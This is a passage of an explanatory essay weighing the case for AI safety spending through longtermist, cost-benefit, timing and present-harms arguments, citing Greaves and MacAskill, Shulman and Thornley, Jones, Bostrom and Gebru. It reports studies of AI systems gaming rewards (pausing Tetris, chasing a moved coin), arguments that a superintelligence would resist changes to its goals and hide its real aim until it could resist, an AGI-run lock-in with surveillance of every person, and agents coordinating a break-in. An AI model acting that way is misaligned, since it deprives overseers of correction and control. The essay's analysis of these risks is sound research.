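AI is the only cause in the table that beats bednets on every estimate, but it also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures draw on a sky survey with a known budget, while Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no quantitative evidence about AI safety work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, which is cautious compared with the median estimate of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least one-hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and each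 $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.

The 1% is a guess, but even if it were 4,000 times too high, AI safety would still match bednets on the smallest estimate of the future's size. The argument fails if the money has no effect or makes things worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that somebody who distrusts every existing project can pay for research to find better ones, or save the money until a good opportunity arises. A critic who makes this objection therefore has to show that research and saving are nearly useless too.

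Their conclusion also depends partly on how neglected the work is. When they wrote, only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on the problem. They say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the best long-term projects already received 10% of world output. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* examines this gap between the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive form, and reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Someone could therefore accept the whole calculation and still think that AI safety deserves only a small part of the world's resources.

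### How AI could make a society permanent

The AI scenarios depend on lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to change once reached. No government in history has come close to lasting a million years. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series and his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology spread new ideas, or their own soldiers and subjects rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove all of these causes.

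Such an institution would need an exact record of its values. A written constitution preserves its writers' words, but nobody can ask them about a problem they never imagined. An AI system that had studied their views in detail could answer on their behalf, and so could a working digital copy of one of their brains. Computers can also protect a record against decay by keeping several copies and using the majority version wherever they differ. If each copy of a digit independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world also protects the record from fires and earthquakes.

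The institution would also need loyal workers. Human officials have their own ambitions, so it would replace them with AI systems that shared its goals. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen set of goals, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. An institution that already dominated the world could ban rival systems and then use safe methods that were too slow or expensive for a company facing competitors. Its founders might also accept AI systems whose values were only close to their own, if the alternative was trusting every future generation of humans.

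Even loyal systems might change their values as they learned about the world, so the institution could keep resetting them to an earlier, tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them vote. If it feared change enough, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress.

The remaining threats come from outside the institution. Spare copies and power stations that don't need sunlight would help it survive an asteroid or a supervolcano. To prevent rebellion, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain already cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and they expect the price to fall. The main dangers left would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

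They are confident that values could be stored and outside threats resisted, but less sure that AI systems would stay loyal without drifting. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could survive without changing at all. If nobody learns to give AI its intended goals, they think ordinary human politics would probably end and AI systems with the wrong goals would take charge.

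Their strongest assumption is that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. They say most of the world's major powers could create it by agreement, but they don't estimate how likely that is. They point out that if societies have a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, they will eventually enter one. For example, a yearly chance of 0.1% gives a chance of about 63% over a thousand years. But the yearly chance need not stay fixed, since people who understood the danger might work to reduce it.

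The evidence for lock-in is also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Karnofsky relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, and Greaves and MacAskill cite an unpublished manuscript of his for the claim that an AI ruler could last as long as civilisation. Riedel also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with two others. Relatively few people have worked out the argument in detail, though that doesn't make it wrong.

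Lock-in could be good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic human rights permanently, or to create a society that could change only through democratic votes and moral reflection. People therefore have reason to care which values are locked in, and to prevent any from being locked in too soon.

### If preventing suffering comes first

Greaves and MacAskill initially assume that the average future life is well worth living. Lukas Gloor argues for a similar priority without that assumption in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His argument is partly for people who mainly want to reduce suffering, and he thinks the far future could contain vastly more suffering than the next few decades.

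Gloor looks for a lever that will keep responding to events after its makers have died. Institutions can do this to some extent. The League of Nations, for instance, failed to prevent the Second World War but helped to shape the United Nations. He calls AI "the ultimate lever" because a superintelligent system would probably try to keep its goals, since letting people change them would make it less likely to achieve them. Such a system might also settle space, which would make the stakes as high as they could be. By contrast, he expects the good that people achieve in a world without superintelligence to fade as societies change. He concludes that altruists should focus on the futures that AI controls, because their efforts could matter most there.

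He describes several ways an AI system could cause suffering even if suffering were not its goal. It might create conscious workers and ignore their welfare, or simulate the evolution of life on many planets and reproduce millions of years of animal pain. Even an attempt to fill space with happy minds could go wrong for a small fraction of them, which would still be a huge number if the total were astronomical. He compares this to factory farming, which hugely increased the number of farmed animals and the suffering that people cause them.

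Gloor's ranking of outcomes differs sharply from maxipok's. If an AI system killed everyone and filled space with machines that felt nothing, he would consider that much better than many other plausible outcomes, because it would contain no suffering. Under maxipok, both kinds of outcome are failures to avoid. Someone who shares Gloor's priorities might therefore fund work to prevent the very worst failures, or to persuade future AI developers to care about unfamiliar minds, before funding work to prevent extinction.

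Gloor's argument needs more than premise 1, that machines can match human intelligence, because an intelligent machine might feel nothing. He replies that most theories of consciousness allow for computers that suffer, and that people would have to be very confident that computers can't suffer before ignoring the possibility. He also denies inventing enormous stakes to win the argument, since both superintelligence and space settlement are consistent with the known laws of physics. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to change the outcome. The problem of fanaticism is whether a very small chance of changing it should guide decisions.

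### Survival or a better future

People who don't put suffering first can also doubt that survival should be the main goal. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argues that improving futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely.

Suppose, for example, that the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be, as a share of the best that people could achieve. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but is heading for a future only 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without reducing the threats would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times larger.

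The result depends on the 10% figure. If humanity is already heading for a future 90% as good as the best, removing the threats to survival would gain 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08, so survival would matter more. People who expect free societies to correct their moral mistakes over time will prefer a figure closer to 90%, while those who think a good future requires getting many difficult questions right, such as how to treat digital minds, will prefer one closer to 10%.

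The comparison also covers only scale. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, and researchers can at least look for ways to stop an AI system from killing people. People agree much less about what the best future would be like, so it is harder to know whether trying to steer towards it would help. But lock-in makes it risky to leave the question to later generations, because whoever controls the first very powerful AI systems might settle it for them. On this view, AI safety has to include preventing a small group from taking power with AI systems that do exactly what their owners intend.

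## The case that the stakes for people alive today are enough

Someone who gives no weight to unborn generations can still want governments to spend heavily on AI safety. If advanced AI might kill most of humanity within a few decades, many of the people at risk are alive now, and governments have the same kind of reason to pay for safer AI as for safer roads. This argument doesn't need premise 4 (the change could last) or premise 7 (long-run effects should weigh heavily).

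In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) worried that talk of longtermism rarely adds anything in practice and might even do harm. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is a central example of a supposedly longtermist cause. Yet he cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when a reader who was 30 in 2022 would be 60. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* makes a similar case for reducing existential risk without any grand philosophy.

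This argument depends more on when a catastrophe would happen than the longtermist argument does, because hardly anybody alive today would still be alive in 2150. A longtermist cares about a catastrophe in 2150 roughly as much as one in 2050.

### Pricing a small cut in the risk

US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They estimate what people will pay for safety, mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, and convert it into the "value of a statistical life". Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

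Now take a possible catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans, and a programme that makes it 0.1 percentage points less likely:

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 expected lives

340,000 × $11.8 million ≈ $4 trillion

That is $11,800 per American, or about 14% of a year's national income, and the calculation counts only people already born. The estimate is generous, since some Americans might survive and the benefit might come years after the spending.

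Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The world population is below nine billion, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. With 330 million Americans, cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 expected lives. At the lowest official value of $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year, to $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025.

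They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even on these terms. They think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

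The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley base on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about particular projects. They ask readers to picture an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly a twentieth of it.

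AI also accounts for very little of the bill. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, such as research on alignment and on what happens inside neural networks. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it made a global catastrophe this decade less likely by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a research grant achieves it. The pandemic measures have better support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. There has been no AI disaster of that size from which to estimate a frequency.

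### How much would be worth spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. Gilson (2026) describes the two worst cases Jones has in mind: somebody uses AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligent AI wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but he thinks the comparison shows how to approach AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year (about $85,000). Because people can't pay without limit, and the official values of a life come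 from choices about far smaller risks, he builds a model in which each extra dollar spent on safety is a greater sacrifice as consumption falls.

In that model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which Jones guesses is at least 0.01. The second is the risk, which he sets at 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of one person's consumption, which is about 180.

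0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model gives a much larger answer. Jones assumes a single 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
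|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, because less money then achieves the same reduction in risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, again leaving out future generations. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

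These results depend on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumes rather than measures. A comparison with Shulman and Thornley suggests how much this matters. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, while their $10 billion for AI comes to $1 billion a year. They added up the likely cost of work that people already know how to do. Jones calculated how much would be worth spending if extra money reduced the risk along a smooth curve, up to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. His result is a good reason to think that spending is too low, but a government couldn't use it to decide what to buy with the second $100 billion.

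### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Shulman and Thornley base their total on Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk from AI at more than 10% before 2070.

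Surveys of AI researchers give similar numbers. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question, and the averages were above 10%, as Jones reports. An average above the median usually means that a minority gave very high answers. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic than the median respondent, and regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

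There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers. Nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. In an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. Even short-range forecasts about AI have gone wrong. In August 2021 a group of forecasters predicted scores on four AI benchmarks for the following June, and two of the actual scores fell outside the ranges they had considered 90% likely.

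The survey question also doesn't quite fit the calculations, because "disempowerment" could leave billions of people alive under machines they don't control. That would be a catastrophe for them, but a price based on deaths doesn't measure it. Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's whole 10% as a risk of mass death, which probably overstates the deaths, although they leave out smaller AI disasters.

Shulman and Thornley also give reasons for worry that don't depend on surveys. AI systems have often earned high scores in ways their designers did not intend. One paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Another, which had learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. Such failures did little harm because people could switch the system off or change its rewards. Like Gloor, Shulman and Thornley think a much more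 capable system might try to stop people from doing so, and they fear that it could hide its real goal until it could resist. These cases show that unintended goals arise in practice, but not how often a powerful system would have them or whether it could act on them.

The argument doesn't need a precise probability. If the true risk over the next decade is 0.5%, a tenth of the survey median, Jones still finds that the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP. With his other inputs unchanged, that amount reaches zero at a risk of around 0.3%, and it is clearly zero at 0.1%. Whether the risk is negligible or at least a few tenths of a per cent therefore matters much more than whether it is 5% or 10%.

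### What this view cannot justify

Cost-benefit analysis limits what governments may ask of people, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth about $4 million to Americans now alive. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the same project saves ten million expected lives. At the same price per life, those are worth $118 trillion, about four times the country's yearly income.

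Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents had no contact with the outside world. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. They argue that no democratic government could keep such a policy going, and that longtermists should publicly commit themselves to the cost-benefit standard instead.

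They also claim that the standard would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, partly because each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only a quarter of a point more. So if the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test, adding the ones that fail it would reduce risk by less than those measures would on their own.

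The example makes diminishing returns plausible, but it doesn't establish "almost as much", and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the gap. A strong longtermist could also reply that the remaining gap is enormous when the future is at stake. Shulman and Thornley's proposal works best as a political compromise that people can accept without agreeing about the value of the future.

Some projects help the distant future but do little for people alive today. A refuge that let a few thousand people rebuild civilisation, for example, would save almost none of today's population. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, and they expect persuasion to make people willing to pay more. In one study, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared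 with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

Ignoring future generations also makes AI stand out less from other dangers. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, because humanity would probably recover from even a terrible war. But he thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about half as likely as an AI catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley expect such a war to kill billions. Somebody who cares only about people alive today therefore has good reason to work on AI, but much less reason to put it far ahead of nuclear war.

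Self-interest may also give people less incentive to invest in prevention as the danger grows. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since they are less likely to see the return on any long-term investment. If the chance of extinction is 1% every year, there is about a 61% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit from a project that takes 50 years to produce results. If it is 5% every year, the chance is about 8%. The paper offers this weaker incentive as one explanation for persistent underspending on prevention. It proposes binding governments in advance, for example through treaties on weapons and international coordination on AI safety. The incentive should weaken less for prevention that works within a few years.

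### How the same reasoning can favour speed

People now alive could also gain much from advanced AI, and some of them will die before it comes. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. But extra years of life keep their value much better than extra possessions, and he found that if AI also reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner analyse the same trade-off between the benefits of AI and the chance of catastrophe in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model so that people can pause AI to work on safety and the economy can grow without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high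 risks, because turning down risky AI no longer means giving up all progress.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument for speed much further. He adopts a person-affecting view for the purposes of the paper and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. The average person has roughly 40 years left, but if superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch now raises life expectancy compared with never launching whenever

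(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

That result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The average also doesn't show how the years are shared out. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the test, but hardly anyone would call that good for humanity. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models give extra years less weight when a life is already long.

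His more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest version, each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying from something else, so it makes sense to wait only while safety work reduces the risk faster than that. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | Safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year |
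|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When the risk is already small, reducing it by one more percentage point is worth about five months of delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted future people and calculated that the same reduction was worth more than ten million years of delay.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test that system directly. He therefore tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. The best date differs from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so both groups should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable young people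 would. If a medical breakthrough slowed ageing without AGI, a much longer wait could make sense for nearly everyone.

Critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as mostly favouring a rush and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong expects people to quote it as vague support for acceleration, although its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Many people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and counting only their own remaining years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, though he also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

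The case for spending on safety still holds. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk is still 19%. If better-funded research could halve the risk each year, the best launch date would be about two years later, when the risk would be 3.4%. People now alive therefore have a stronger reason to pay for faster safety research than to support a long delay. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) points out that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so sharing safety techniques with them might tempt them to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

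## The case for starting from the effects AI has now

The argument based on the lives of people now alive still depends on a catastrophe that has not happened. Some critics would rather set priorities according to the harm AI already does. Among the best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that today's harms have known victims and are better documented, and that courts and regulators can hold somebody responsible for them. They also argue that talk of distant danger benefits the companies that build AI.

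### Known victims and better evidence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023) replied that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. It listed people being harmed, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. DAIR wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores them.

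Much of this argument is about fairness. If an employer's scheduling software leaves a worker underpaid, she has a claim against the employer now. If a government tells her to wait because a future catastrophe could hurt far more people, she stays underpaid due to a forecast that she had no part in making and that may never come true.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list further harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, defamation, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Researchers can study all of these directly, which they cannot do with human extinction. If police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face match, investigators can examine the image, the software and the officers' decisions, and count how often such arrests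 happen.

Hanna and Bender also distrust the evidence that AI is becoming powerful, because so much of it comes from AI companies. They point to a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4, and to OpenAI's claim that the model could solve problems it had not seen in training. Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim because the company did not disclose the training data.

The complaint about secrecy is fair, but Hanna and Bender go further. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and deny that the models can reason. That is hard to reconcile with events in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) planned and coordinated a break-in at another company. Whatever those agents understood, they were able to do damage, which the comparison to a Magic 8 Ball leaves out.

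Present harms can also be hard to measure. A 2023 article from the Oxford Internet Institute estimated that cooling a medium-sized data centre takes 360,000 gallons of water a day, but warned that nobody could be sure of AI's full environmental impact because the necessary data were not public. Critics see this as a reason to make companies publish more, and the advantage that present harms have in evidence depends partly on whether they succeed.

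Gebru and Torres also object to the idea of making AGI safe. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but that nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI. For example, engineers can check whether a program built to read X-rays misses tumours, but they have no definite list of things to check in a system meant to do anything. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify their choices.

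Someone who fears extinction could accept the point about testing and treat it as a reason not to build AGI. Gebru and Torres would agree, and they also trace the goal of AGI to the eugenics movement. They group the beliefs behind that goal under the label TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. The history may help explain why people want to build AGI, but it can't settle how dangerous AGI would be.

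### Accountability and the companies' interests

DAIR argues that responsibility for harm lies with the people who build AI systems, and that describing the systems as "powerful digital minds" hides this. It wants companies to document their training data and model design, make clear when text or images come from a machine, and be accountable for what their products produce. DAIR had recommended some of the measures in the pause letter, including watermarks for synthetic media.

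Gebru still holds this view. In the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she argued that existing laws should already make AI companies liable, and that the companies are instead engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A month later, in the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she discussed whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme, and described the environmental harm from data centres that she thinks aren't really necessary.

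*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, makes a similar argument. It warns that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. It also says such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

Bender repeated the second complaint in 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, journalists mostly assumed that the people who build the technology must know best, while ignoring critics or treating them as token sceptics.

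Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects the theory that AI companies' warnings about risk are marketing. If they were, they failed badly, because warnings like Coxon's led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products.

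These are good replies to the claim that the warnings are only advertising. They work less well against the claim that companies benefit from drawing attention to future systems, since a law that applies only to AI more powerful than anything on sale costs a company little today. But a company's interest in a warning doesn't make the warning false. Gebru's suspicion is a reason to get evidence from people the companies don't pay, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is.

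### Testing the claim of distraction

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues turn this into an argument with two premises: such talk has four effects, and anything with those effects distracts people from present harm. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present problems.

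| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate | They already had money and influence, and many academics and campaigners have joined the debate too |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | They also respond to present ones. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures |
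| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The larger problem is that the examples only show politicians and companies kept paying attention to present harms, not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Without that talk, California might have passed the same number of deepfake laws or more.

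An experiment can make that comparison, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

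One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

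The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing so many makes some false positives likely, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
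| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

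The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. One result fits the distraction theory. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference did not appear in the larger third study, where participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

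This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightening headlines push ordinary worries out of people's minds, but it can't show what happens to funding or legislation. The participants were members of the public answering questions soon after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage could have other effects. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a foundation with $10 million has to divide it between problems such as wage theft and runaway AI, and a parliament has limited time for debate.

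Researchers would have to track money, staff and laws to find distraction of that kind. They would need to examine cases such as the UK's decision in 2025 to remove bias from the remit of its AI Security Institute.

Even someone who cares mainly about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about AI's present harms, because extinction may not be the best subject for winning public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

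### What people actually disagree about

If the dispute were mainly about values, better evidence about AI would do little to settle it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into five types of premise: facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject and identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

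On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts and 11.1% about values, although forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover if those measures failed.

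Arguments about jobs depended even more on forecasts, which accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. But there were too few of these arguments for the difference to be statistically significant.

The study covers the guests of one podcast, who don't represent everyone in the debate. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check didn't cover the later comparison of arguments.

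The study also compares people who disagree about the same risk, but the dispute between longtermists and critics like Gebru is partly about which risk should come first. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about what society owes to the people AI is hurting now. Koçak and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that evidence could narrow the dispute over how dangerous AI is, but less reason to expect agreement on priorities.

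### The incidents of 2026

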